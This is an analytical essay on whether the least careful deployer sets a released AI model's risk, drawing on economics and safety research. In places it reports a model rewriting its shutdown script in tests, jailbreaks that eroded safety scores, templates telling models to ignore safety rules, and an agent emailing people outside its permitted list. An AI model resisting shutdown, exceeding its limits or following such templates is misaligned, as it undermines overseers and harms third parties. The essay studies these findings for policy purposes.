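# Does the Least Careful Deployer Set the Risk of a Widely Released AI Model?

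## How one model reaches many deployers, and the claim to be tested

A general-purpose AI model is a trained program that can answer questions, write text and code, and carry out tasks on a computer. Its *developer* is the organisation that trains it and decides how to release it. Most developers serve only part of the public directly. Other companies and individuals build the model into their own products, such as a clinic's note-taking tool or a shop's chatbot. A *deployer* is anyone who runs a model or builds it into a product that others use. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) describes the same arrangement, in which developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic supply models and deployers adapt them for end users.

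Some deployers screen every request and test their products before launch, while others do neither. Some people in AI policy argue from this difference that the least careful deployer determines how much harm a widely released model does. If they are right, a developer deciding whether to release a model should give far more weight to its least careful customer than to its responsible ones.

A deployer's *care level* is how reliably it prevents harmful use and harmful errors, expressed where possible as the share it blocks. A company that stops 95 of every 100 harmful requests has a care level of 95 percent. The *weakest deployer* is the one with the lowest care level among all those able to run the model, who can include people the developer has never dealt with.

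Misuse and accidents need separate figures, because a company can be strict about fraud and sloppy about wrong medical advice. Harm counts as misuse if somebody intends it and as an accident otherwise. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, by Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, similarly distinguishes misuse from "reckless use", which comes from misguided or uninformed action. The report grew out of a workshop that the non-profit Partnership on AI and the software platform GitHub held in April 2024.

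### From the developer to the end user

Srikumar and colleagues map eight kinds of actor around an openly released model, from the suppliers of chips and data to the people who use the finished product. Four roles are enough here: developer, distributor, deployer and end user. A *distributor*, such as a cloud platform, a reseller or a site that hosts model files, passes a model on without building the final product. Roles are defined by activity, so one firm can hold several. In their map, GitHub shares model components, Civitai runs models for its visitors, and Hugging Face does both. A site that runs a model for visitors acts as a deployer as well as a distributor.

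The models of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reach people along all four of the usual channels.

The shortest route is the developer's own app. When a person types a question into DeepSeek's chat service, the model runs on DeepSeek's servers and the answer comes back without passing through another company. DeepSeek is therefore both developer and deployer, and it has a care level like any other deployer, though not necessarily the highest.

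The second channel is the API (application programming interface), which lets another company's software send requests to the model and receive its answers. The model stays on the developer's servers while the deployer builds a product around it. End users may not know which model is answering. WitnessAI, a security vendor, warns its customers that other firms' products may run on DeepSeek because it is cheap. Some developers also let API customers fine-tune a model by training it further on their own examples. This lets customers change how the model behaves without having a copy of it.

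In the third channel, a cloud platform runs the model on its own machines and sells access to its customers. The customers still have *API access*, because the model stays on someone else's servers, but those servers belong to the platform instead of the developer. The platform needs a contract with the developer to offer a closed model, but it needs only the published files to offer most of DeepSeek's models. WitnessAI says this route helps privacy, because a managed Western cloud service keeps customers' prompts out of systems based in China. This route also prevents DeepSeek from seeing what those customers do.

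The last channel is *open weights*. A model's weights are the numbers set by training, and anyone who has them can run the model. DeepSeek publishes its weights for download, mostly under the MIT licence, which places very few conditions on users. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that most leading Chinese models are released this way. A person who downloads the weights can run them privately, alter them, pass them on, or open a service for others, starting a new chain with its own deployers and end users.

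The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot access to models whose weights, data and code are all free to use. The four channels fall between these extremes. A developer can offer the same model through several channels and can make a closed model open later, but cannot then close it again.

### What the developer can still do after release

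Five kinds of control matter once a model is released. The developer may be able to *filter* requests and answers, *log* them, *update* the version in use, *suspend* a customer or a whole service, and *recall* the model so that nobody can run it. The row for cloud platforms applies to a closed model.

| Channel | Filter | Log | Update | Suspend | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | Yes | Yes, by user account | Yes, for everyone at once | Yes, one user or the whole service | Yes, by switching the model off |
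| API | Yes, at the model, though not in the rest of the deployer's product | Yes, by deployer; the end user is often invisible | Yes | Yes, one deployer or all of them | Yes, by switching the model off |
| Resale through a cloud platform | Partly; the contract decides | Often only the platform | Yes, once the platform installs the new version | Through the platform | Through the platform |
| Open weights | No | No | Can publish a new version, which nobody has to install | No | No |

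Developers do have the power described in the upper rows. In June 2026, a United States export-control order restricted access to two of Anthropic's models based on users' nationality. The Next Web reported that Anthropic found the rule impractical to enforce across a shared cloud service and switched both models off worldwide. A developer that has released a model's weights cannot switch off the copies other people hold.

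When a cloud platform resells a model, the platform holds the controls instead of the original developer. Srikumar and colleagues point out that a hosting service which runs models directly can monitor use much as an application developer can. How much of this the original developer can see or direct depends on its contract with the platform. If the model's weights are already public, the platform needs no contract, and the developer is in the position shown in the bottom row.

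*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to a model's capability, lists what a host gives up with each downloaded copy, including the ability to set rate limits, detect unusual activity, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The new owner can fine-tune the copy, remove its safety mechanisms, compress it to run on cheaper hardware or connect it to other tools without the developer's knowledge.

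A little influence over released weights remains. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting sites can take model files down, which considerably hinders casual misusers, although a motivated person can still find a stored or re-posted copy. The licence also comes with the weights, but it is a legal restriction that someone has to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged military use of Meta's open-weight models, which Meta's licence prohibited.

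### Service-level and model-level safeguards

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for working code to break into a hospital's network. A filter on the server may detect the request and block it before the model produces anything. If the filter misses it, the model may still refuse, because its developer trained it to refuse such requests. The filter is a *service-level safeguard*, as are logs and account bans, which also run on the server. The refusal is a *model-level safeguard*, as is any lack of dangerous knowledge that results from leaving material out of the training data. Model-level safeguards are part of the weights, so someone who downloads the model receives them but not the service-level ones.

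Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) gives an idea of how much guardrails can matter. Concordia, a Beijing safety consultancy, tested the August version of DeepSeek's flagship model with and without additional guardrails. DeepSeek paid for the work but had no say over the findings. In tests where the model could rewrite the script that was about to shut it down, it did so in 40 percent of the relevant cases without the added guardrails and in 12 percent with them. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the added guardrails account for the 28-point gap. Concordia urges some caution about this result because the model often showed signs of recognising shutdown tests as tests.

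The shutdown figures concern behaviour that no user asked for. To test deliberate misuse, Concordia AI ran jailbreak attacks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals, and adapted them to the model's responses. The model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails restored 18.2 to 47.3 points depending on the type of risk, with the largest gain for biological risks.

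A deployer that downloads V4 Pro starts from the unguarded figures. It can add its own filters and approach or surpass the guarded figures, add nothing, or use fine-tuning to remove the model's built-in refusals. The same set of weights therefore ends up deployed with many different levels of care.

DeepSeek's risk policy of 3 December 2026 follows the same division. It combines safety training in the model, guardrails on the service, and further measures for open-weight releases, including published documentation and licence terms (程, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, 2026). Open-weight releases are treated separately because the server's guardrails do not come with the weights and DeepSeek has less control over later use (刘, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 2026). Hosted and open-weight releases now need separate approvals, so clearance for the hosted service does not automatically carry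 over to the weights (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026).

### The claim as an argument

Set out in steps, the claim runs as follows.

1. Harm concentrates in the least careful deployers.
2. People whom one deployer blocks can find and reach those least careful deployers.
3. The developer cannot hold every deployer to a minimum care level after release.

**Conclusion:** the weakest deployer sets the risk, so release decisions should assume it.

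Suppose a hundred companies run the same model. Ninety-nine of them block 99 percent of harmful requests, and the last blocks 10 percent. By premise 1, most of the harm passes through that last company. By premise 2, a fraudster whom the others turn away will end up there too. By premise 3, the developer can neither make the company improve nor cut it off. The safeguards at the other ninety-nine companies then do very little to stop a persistent fraudster.

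Each premise rules out a case in which the claim would fail. If harm were spread evenly, the average deployer would matter more than the least careful one. If misusers gave up after a refusal, a careless deployer would endanger only the customers it already had. If the developer could enforce a minimum level of care, it could limit how careless any deployer was.

Premise 2 applies only to misuse, because people do not look for a chatbot that gives wrong drug doses. For accidents, the argument has to rest on the other two premises.

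Read strictly, "sets" in the conclusion means that total harm depends only on how careful the least careful deployer is, so it does not change when other deployers become more careful. Read loosely, it means that the least careful deployer accounts for a large share of the harm. The conclusion also combines a factual claim with advice. A person can accept the claim and reject the advice, for instance because the benefits of a release outweigh even the harm that its least careful deployer would do.

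### Who leans on the claim and who resists it

People who would restrict open weights rely on this claim most heavily. *MAIAM* proposes keeping less capable models open and withholding the weights of the most capable tier. It argues, much as premise 3 does, that after a download the question becomes whether anyone can still control the ecosystem around the model, rather than whether the model is safe.

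Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, use much of the same reasoning but stop short of that recommendation. They write for Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open weights itself. They argue that an open release reaches ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced organisations all at once, and that the developer cannot admit some and exclude others. The groups also help one another, since a professional team can strip a model's safeguards once and post the result for ordinary users to download. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge an open model by the worst that a capable outsider could make it do, and to treat it as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

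Anthropic accepted part of the argument in a July 2026 statement. It agreed that open-weight models potentially carry more risk, because guardrails and monitoring are very hard to apply to them and nobody can withdraw them. It still opposed a ban, and asked for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. On this view, the tests should determine whether open models are riskier.

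That statement answered an open letter of 24 July 2026, in which a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft called on policymakers to promote open-weight models (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) lists Meta, Google and OpenAI among the signatories and traces the push to the debut of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. The case made in the letter, which Microsoft (2026) published, is that organisations can choose a model that suits the job and the budget, and that competition keeps the gains from being concentrated in a few hands. When such benefits are weighed against harms, the harm done by the worst deployer is one consideration among many.

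Other critics judge a release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. They can accept that a careless deployer will do damage and still ask whether the same damage would have happened without the release. The Next Web also objects to restriction itself, arguing that limiting one category of capable model takes it away from people who follow the rules without removing the capability from the world.

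## When the weakest deployer decides the outcome and when it does not

Whether one careless deployer can undo the work of ninety-nine careful ones depends on the *aggregation rule*, which combines all the deployers' levels of care into one overall risk. Economists have studied such rules for decades in connection with public goods such as flood defences, which protect everyone in a town, including people who did nothing to build them.

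### Three rules from the economics of public goods

Economists long assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what individuals contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, added two alternatives to this rule. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied all three rules to computer systems that many people maintain and illustrated them with city walls.

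Under *total effort*, protection depends on the sum of the contributions, as when builders strengthen one wall together. Under *weakest link*, it depends on the smallest contribution, as when an enemy climbs the wall at its lowest point. Under *best shot*, it depends on the largest contribution, as when a city has several walls and only the highest one has to hold.

Read strictly, the claim about the weakest deployer means that AI deployment follows the weakest-link rule. Under the total-effort rule, every deployer's care would count. The best-shot rule, under which the most careful deployer determines the outcome, is rarer, but it can apply to information. If one deployer finds a flaw in a model served through an API and reports it, the developer can fix it for everyone. A ban shared among deployers would work similarly.

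The rules also lead to different predictions about who does too little. In Varian's model, each party gains a value *v* if the system works and pays a cost *c* for each unit of effort *x*. It chooses its effort to maximise

*v* · *P*(*F*) − *c* · *x*

where *F* is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of everyone's effort. *P* is the probability that the system works, which rises with *F* at a diminishing rate.

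Under total effort, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work. It adds effort until the benefit it gets from another unit no longer justifies the cost. The result is more protection than any other party would have provided, so the others free ride. Protection still falls short of the ideal because the party doing the work ignores how its effort benefits the others. Best shot leads to the same outcome in Varian's model.

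Nobody can free ride in the weakest-link case, because protection depends only on the lowest contribution. Effort above that level adds no protection, so everyone matches the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost. Lower levels of effort can also be stable. If all parties expect the others to do nothing, none has a reason to start. Varian thinks the highest stable level is the likely outcome, because every party prefers it.

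Suppose a hundred identical deployers each value a working system at ten times the cost of one unit of effort, and let *P*(*F*) = 1 − e^(−*F*). Under the total-effort rule, self-interested deployers stop at a 10 percent chance of failure, although 0.1 percent would be best for the group. Under the weakest-link rule, they can reach the same 10 percent, which is also best for the group because reducing the risk further would require extra effort from all hundred deployers instead of just one.

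Hirshleifer found that people underprovide a public good less under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, and more under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this prediction on people who contributed in sequence. The results strongly supported the theory under all three rules.

These findings are less reassuring for AI because they assume that every party gains from protection, and a deployer may lose nothing when a fraudster uses its service. Its *v* is then close to zero, and under weakest link its indifference determines the outcome for everyone. Varian also shows that when care is harder for some parties than for others, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as more parties join, because a newcomer may find care harder than anyone else does, while a total-effort system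 becomes more reliable because a newcomer may find it easier.

### One careless deployer among a hundred

In a simple example, 100 deployers run the same model and handle equal traffic. Ninety-nine of them fulfil 1 percent of the harmful requests they receive, which is a care level of 99 percent. The other fulfils 80 percent, a care level of 20 percent. Misusers send 10,000 harmful requests in total.

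If the misusers spread evenly, each deployer receives 100 of these requests. The 99 careful deployers fulfil one each and the careless one fulfils 80, for a total of 179, or 1.79 percent of all harmful requests. The careless deployer receives 1 percent of the traffic but causes about 45 percent of the harm.

These figures support the loose reading of the claim but contradict the strict one. If each of the 99 other deployers became ten times stricter, successes would fall from 179 to about 90. If the careless deployer instead became as strict as the others are now, successes would fall slightly less, to 100.

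The least careful deployer can largely determine the success rate when misusers can choose where to go. *Displacement* is the move of a blocked misuser or deployer to another deployer, model or supplier. Suppose half the misusers end up at the careless deployer. It receives 5,000 of the 10,000 harmful requests and fulfils 4,000 of them, while the other deployers together fulfil 50, so the success rate is 40.5 percent. Making the 99 careful deployers ten times stricter would prevent only 45 of the 4,050 successes and leave the rate at about 40 percent.

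Displacement does not have to be that large to matter. If a share *m* of the misusers goes to the careless deployer, the success rate is 0.01 + 0.79*m*. The careless deployer causes more harm than all the others combined once *m* exceeds about 1.2 percent, which is barely more than its even share of the traffic. With a tenth of the misusers, it causes 90 percent of the harm, although the overall success rate is only 8.9 percent.

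Counting successes suits a harm such as fraud, where each fulfilled request can create another victim. Some attackers need only one success, such as a single working piece of malware. Suppose such an attacker tries each deployer once and the deployers' answers are independent. The chance that all 99 careful deployers refuse is 0.99^99, or about 37 percent, so at least one complies about 63 percent of the time even without the careless deployer. With the careless deployer included, the chance that all 100 refuse is 0.37 × 0.2, or about 7 percent, so the attacker succeeds about 93 percent of the time.

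The risk therefore depends on the number of deployers as well as on the least careful one. One careless deployer adds as much risk for this attacker as about 160 careful ones. A market of 260 deployers, all careful, would let the request through 93 percent of the time.

| How misusers behave | Success rate at the start | Careless deployer raised to the others' standard | The other 99 made ten times stricter |
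|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 1.79% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Half go to the careless deployer | 40.5% | 1.0% | 40.05% |
| All go to the careless deployer | 80% | 1.0% | 80% |
| Need one success and try every deployer once | 93% | 63% | 82% |

In the bottom row, neither change alone lowers the attacker's chance much. If the 99 careful deployers become ten times stricter and the careless one also rises to a care level of 99 percent, the chance falls to about 10 percent. Raising the careless deployer's standard lowers the attacker's chance by 29 percentage points if the others stay at their original level, and by 72 points if they have become stricter.

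Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, analyse a contest with the same imbalance, in which a defender has to hold every front and an attacker has to win only one. With many fronts, the defender's expected payoff falls to zero, even if defence has the advantage at each front. Sometimes the defender's best choice is to give up without a fight. The result depends on the attacker needing only one win. In the standard Colonel Blotto game, reviewed in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026), two sides divide limited budgets among several contests. Each side scores the total value of the contests it wins, so a defender that loses one contest keeps what it won in the others.

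### What decides which rule applies

Let *f* be the share of harmful requests or errors that a deployer lets through, which is 1 minus its care level. Let *w* be the share of all such requests or errors that arise at that deployer. Total harm, as a share of what could go wrong, is then

*H* = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ

For accidents, each deployer should be weighted by its share of use, because errors occur roughly in proportion to use. Suppose the percentages in the example are the shares of harmful errors that each deployer misses. If the careless deployer has 0.1 percent of all use, it causes about 7 percent of the harm. If it has 20 percent, it causes 95 percent of the harm, and the overall share of errors missed rises from about 1.1 percent to 16.8 percent. A very careless deployer with few users can cause less harm than a slightly careless one with millions. The weights should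 also reflect severity, since an error in a dosing tool can do more damage than one in a recipe app.

Misusers who can move change the weights by leaving deployers with a low *f* for the one with the highest, so *H* approaches that deployer's *f*. Overall protection then approaches the lowest care level, as the weakest-link rule predicts. Hirshleifer's (1985) correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot* gives a formula that connects the two rules by ranking contributions from smallest to largest and attaching a weight to each. Equal weights produce the sum, and a weight of one on the smallest contribution and zero on the rest produces the minimum. In the example, if half the misusers go to the careless deployer, it has a weight of one half and each of the others has a weight of about half a percent. Partial displacement therefore puts a market somewhere between total effort and weakest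 link.

Harms that require a single success follow a different formula:

*H* = 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂) … (1 − *f*ₙ)

The product includes a factor for each deployer, so each one's care makes some difference. Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, use an equivalent expression for airlines that pass luggage to one another. A bomb transferred from a second careless airline adds to the expected loss only if a bomb from the first has not already destroyed the plane. They apply the same reasoning to other events that can happen only once, such as a bankruptcy or a death.

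A single model can produce all three patterns. The harm from a chatbot's wrong medical advice depends on how many people receive it, fraud depends on which deployers fraudsters use, and an attacker looking for one piece of malware may try many deployers in turn. The claim that the weakest deployer sets a model's overall risk groups together harms that are reduced by different measures.

### When failures are not independent

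The 63 percent and 93 percent figures are valid only if refusals at different deployers are statistically independent, which is doubtful when all of them run the same model. The model's refusals come from the same training, so a request that succeeds at one deployer will often succeed at another, unless the deployers' own filters differ.

Researchers call this *algorithmic monoculture*. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal study of it to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can suit each decision-maker and still lower overall welfare, because all of them make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that errors can also be correlated across different models, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. This gives a reason to doubt that safeguards fail independently,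 particularly where the underlying model is the same, although forecasting errors differ from failures to refuse harmful requests and some of the answers may have leaked into the training data.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that two models' results can be correlated even if neither influences the other. If both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones, they will agree more often than chance would suggest. Harmful requests also vary in difficulty. Suppose one request in ten is so well disguised that each careful deployer fulfils it 10 percent of the time, and the careful deployers refuse all the others. Each still fulfils 1 percent of harmful requests on average, but an attacker who tries a randomly chosen request with all 99 succeeds only 10 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent if every request were equally difficult. If the careless deployer fulfils 80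 percent of both kinds of request, including it raises the attacker's success rate to 82 percent.

Dependence therefore makes the weakest deployer more important when an attacker needs only one success. In the extreme case, every request that gets past a careful deployer also gets past the careless one, so trying the 99 careful deployers as well does not raise the attacker's chance above the 80 percent they have with the careless one alone.

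The harm also becomes more concentrated. A well-disguised request succeeds at about ten of the 99 careful deployers, while an ordinary one succeeds at none. Anyone who finds a good disguise can use it in many places before deployers notice. For accidents, a shared fault doesn't change the expected total, but it causes many errors at once, which may be worse than the same number spread over a year.

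### When finding a careless deployer is costly

In the table rows where misusers gather at the careless deployer, they know where it is and can reach it without effort or expense. Heal and Kunreuther cite the 1988 bombing of Pan Am flight 103 as a case of attackers choosing a weak point. The bomb started on another airline in Malta and reached the Pan Am plane in London as transferred luggage. Heal and Kunreuther presume that the bombers chose Malta because security there seemed weaker.

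Research on cybercrime suggests that attackers may not be able to search freely for the weakest target. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) observes that most internet users escape harm in a given year, although many of them take poor precautions. A weakest-link analysis would predict far more damage. The paper proposes that a criminal who attacks large numbers of people needs to make a profit on average. Learning the name of one customer's dog may open one bank account, but learning a million dogs' names costs more than the accounts are worth. The outcome of such an attack therefore depends on something closer to the total effort of all users than to the precautions of the weakest one.

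Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, calculates how hard it can be for an attacker to find profitable targets. Let *d* be the share of targets that would be profitable, and let *T* be the share of attacks that must succeed for the attacker to break even. The attacker then needs visible signs that are about *T*/*d* times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. If one target in 10,000 is profitable and one attack in 20 must succeed, the signs must be about 500 times as common. Most profitable targets go unharmed because attackers cannot pick them out cheaply.

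With one careless deployer among 100, the same break-even rate requires signs only five times as common. The other conditions are also more favourable to AI misusers than to the criminals in Herley's analysis. A fraudster can test a deployer by typing a request, see the answer at once, and keep returning to a careless deployer for as long as it remains available. Herley notes that two billion internet users vastly outnumber criminals, so they cannot each face a persistent attacker, but AI misusers may well outnumber deployers.

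Trying several deployers still takes time, because an attacker must open accounts, and a deployer may ban anyone who tests it. An attacker who tries ten of the 100 deployers at random, once each, has about a 17 percent chance of success if the attempts are independent. An attacker who knows which deployer is careless has an 80 percent chance with one attempt and a 96 percent chance with two independent attempts. Published reviews, forum posts and lists of unfiltered services would therefore help misusers more than extra persistence. These calculations do not show whether blocked misusers actually move to other deployers in large numbers, which is an empirical question.

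Cost also matters less when the expected gain is very large. Herley concedes that the traditional assumption, that an attacker tries every route until one works, suits high-security settings. It fits a group seeking a weapon better than a person sending spam, because the group does not need to profit from each attempt.

### When care levels respond to one another

In the example, each deployer's level of care also stays fixed, but a company that loses customers to a laxer rival may relax its own filters.

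Heal and Kunreuther show how such reactions can produce two stable outcomes. In their airline model, screening luggage removes the risk from an airline's own passengers' bags but not from bags that arrive from other airlines. Paying for screening is therefore less attractive when few others screen, because the airline may lose a plane anyway, and becomes worthwhile when most others do. As a result, an industry can settle at a high or a low level of care with the same costs. In some cases, a change in behaviour by a single firm or a small group leads all the others to follow.

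If deployers reacted similarly, a careless company would increase harm in two ways. It would fulfil harmful requests itself, and it would give other companies less reason to refuse them. The calculation in the example counts only the first effect. The company whose change would lead the rest of the market to change does not have to be the least careful one, so a developer might reduce harm more by persuading a large, influential deployer than by pursuing the worst one.

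Competition can also increase care. *Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) adds a "weakest target" game, in which the attacker strikes only whoever has the least protection. Each player then wants slightly more protection than the least protected one, so the players keep overtaking one another. In almost all settings, they spend more on protection than would be best for the group. *Multidefender Security Games* (2015) finds that separate defenders also tend to overinvest when an attack on one target rarely spreads to others, because strong security at one defender sends the attacker to another.

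AI deployers have less reason to join this race. In both games the attacker harms the party with weak protection, but when a deployer helps a fraudster, the loss usually falls on a stranger. The deployer therefore has little reason to avoid being the weakest unless it also faces fines, lawsuits or bad publicity. The players in Grossklags and colleagues' game could benefit from leaving one of them unprotected to draw all the attacks. That solution fails for AI deployers because outsiders would suffer the harm from the misusers an unprotected deployer attracts.

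Attackers can also change their behaviour. Varian adds an adversary to his model and finds that the side with the lower ratio of cost to benefit prevails. If that is the defender, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter it. Ninety-nine strict deployers cannot discourage an attacker who has an easy alternative, but raising the lowest level of care could, because a misuser who meets real difficulty everywhere may stop trying. The example leaves out this benefit because it treats the number of harmful requests as fixed.

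### How the claim differs from the unilateralist's curse

People sometimes make the similar-sounding argument that if several developers can build a dangerous model, the one least worried about the danger will release it. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general problem. Several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each takes it only if it seems good for the world. Their judgements contain errors, so a harmful action will happen if even one of them overestimates its value enough.

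If *N* actors each have an independent chance *p* of making that mistake, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Ten actors with a 5 percent chance of error each have about a 40 percent chance of producing at least one mistaken action, even if all of them are careful, well informed and selfless. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported rabbits to Australia in 1859, believing that a few could do little harm, when many others could have done so and had not.

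The unilateralist's curse is easy to confuse with the weakest-deployer claim because its formula is the same as the one for an attacker who needs a single success. The curse concerns errors of judgement in deciding whether to do something, while the weakest-deployer claim concerns failures to block harm once the model is in use. A deployer can fulfil 80 percent of harmful requests because filters cost money, without having formed a view about what is good for the world. The weakest-deployer claim could also be true of a model that only one developer could build, where the curse could not arise.

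*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) distinguishes two problems among frontier AI developers. The first is that competition gives them an incentive to cut corners while other firms bear most of the cost of a disaster. The second is the unilateralist's curse, which would remain even if every developer were purely altruistic, because a larger number of uncoordinated firms makes a harmful mistake more likely.

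The remedies differ too. Against the curse, Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people in such a situation become less willing to act alone. They might share information, vote, or demand stronger evidence before acting. In one version of their model, a single actor should go ahead whenever the estimated value is above zero, but with four actors, each should wait for an estimate of about 1, which is one standard deviation of the estimation error. These measures would not help with a careless deployer, which needs better filters or a reason to install them.

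*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not support the case for conformity, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with access to them presumably thought it wrong to do so. They answer that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse was a useful counterweight. The objection applies to a developer deciding whether to publish weights, since an unpopular release may do more good than harm, but not to a deployer that fulfils a fraudster's request.

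Both problems can affect the same model. A developer that underestimates how careless its deployers will be is more likely than its rivals to think a release worthwhile, so the models that reach the public may tend to come from developers who made that mistake. Independence matters here, as it does for refusals. If all ten developers rely on the same study of deployers, the chance that at least one of them errs would be closer to 5 percent than to 40 percent, but nearly all of them would err together.

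## Does harm concentrate in the least careful deployers?

Testing premise 1 directly would require three figures for every company running a given model: how much people use it there, how much harm results, and how reliably the company prevents that harm. Nobody publishes these figures for any model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes ample evidence that criminals use AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, but limited systematic data on how common or severe these harms are.

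The third figure has to be measured independently of the harm, for example by testing the company's filters. If people call a deployer careless because harm came from it, premise 1 is true only by definition.

A deployer's share of the harm means little without its share of the use, because a company with 40 percent of both is exactly average. The careless deployer among the hundred has 1 percent of the use and 45 percent of the harm, so it lets through harmful requests at 45 times the average rate, provided that such requests arrive in proportion to use. If misusers seek the company out, the ratio reflects both its carelessness and its popularity with them.

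### Exposed servers

Some careless deployments can be found by scanning the internet. Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models on one's own computer. It normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet, often without a login. *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, reports a search for such open servers by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security firm SentinelOne, and Censys, a company that scans the internet. Over 293 days, they recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 servers in 130 countries.

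About 23,000 servers, 13 percent of the total, had more than 100 observations each and produced nearly 76 percent of all observations. Another 36 percent of the servers appeared only once and contributed less than 1 percent of observations.

This resembles the pattern that premise 1 predicts, but the scan measured exposure and persistence. It did not record what people asked the models to do or whether anyone was harmed. Servers that stay online longer also turn up in more scans. Based on the published totals, persistent servers appeared about 240 times each on average, and the others about 11 times. SentinelLABS infers that most of the security risk comes from the persistent servers, since attackers prefer machines that stay online. That is plausible, but it is a judgement about attackers' opportunities rather than evidence of harm.

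At least 201 servers, about one in 870, ran standard "uncensored" templates, which instruct a model to ignore its safety rules. The true number is probably higher, because the scan captured only the instructions that servers exposed. The count is also a poor measure of how many servers a misuser could exploit, since anyone who can send requests to an open server can usually include such instructions.

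Nearly half the servers advertised tool-calling, which lets a model operate other software. On such a machine, a stranger's request might expose the owner's files as well as produce harmful text. The owner of an open server, who already pays for the electricity strangers use, can therefore be a victim as well as a careless deployer.

The scan cannot be used to compare careless deployers with careful ones, because an Ollama server is invisible from the internet by default and the search found only those that somebody had opened. Most of these servers also ran fairly small models, compressed to fit ordinary hardware. Such models may be good enough to write spam but much less useful for a sophisticated cyberattack, so the number of servers would be a poor measure of how severe the harm is, even if every server had attracted misusers.

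Later accounts have blurred the difference between exposure and harm. OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws*, a machine-written entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, says hackers are already exploiting thousands of these models for scams and child sexual abuse material, and classifies the scan as evidence of "realized harms". SentinelLABS documented the opportunity for such crimes but did not count actual cases. The monitor carries a notice that its contents are not the OECD's official views.

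### The same model with and without written limits

Premise 1 also requires deployers of the same model to differ substantially in the harm they let through. Voroshilov (2026) tested this in *Intent Drift at SME Scale* using an AI agent, a model that carries out a task in steps using software tools. The test simulated a Hong Kong asset manager with 38 staff and 415 invented contacts. The agent ran on the DeepSeek model deepseek-chat and had to email quarterly results to current clients who were professional investors and had consented to marketing. Only 14 people met all three conditions.

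One version of the agent's standing instructions included these conditions. The other only described the agent as helping with client communications and quarterly reporting, which Voroshilov considers typical of small firms. In both versions, a simulated manager sent up to six increasingly impatient messages asking for more recipients but never gave permission to contact anyone else. Each version ran 15 times.

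The agent emailed ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs when the conditions were written down and in 13 of 15 when they were not. If writing them down made no difference, a gap at least this wide would appear by chance about once in 400 experiments. (The paper's abstract gives two breaches instead of four, but that figure comes from a milder test with three messages.) In the worst run the agent emailed 220 people, and the firm had no proof of consent for 131 of them. Under Hong Kong law, marketing to people without their consent can be punished by up to three years in prison.

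The agent searched for contacts outside the permitted group in all 30 runs, across both versions, but the written conditions mostly prevented it from emailing them. Voroshilov then added four inexpensive controls to the vague version: a stated purpose, a restricted search tool, a log, and a check before each email. With these controls, the agent contacted no ineligible people in 15 runs, and in 13 of them it reached all 14 eligible clients.

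According to the paper's subtitle, deployment practice, "not model capability", determines whether agents comply. The experiment supports the claim about deployment practice better than the claim about model capability. Voroshilov tried only one other model, GPT-4o, and only with the vague instructions, in two runs that both hit a step limit before finishing. Both runs went wrong in the same way, which suggests that the problem is not peculiar to one model. But they cannot show that the choice of model matters less than the instructions, which would require testing several models with both versions of the instructions.

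Voroshilov calls the result an existence proof, not an estimate of how often real firms break the law. The study covers one imaginary firm and one task. Voroshilov designed the four controls, was the only person to decide what counted as a breach, and has a commercial interest in advising Hong Kong firms on AI governance.

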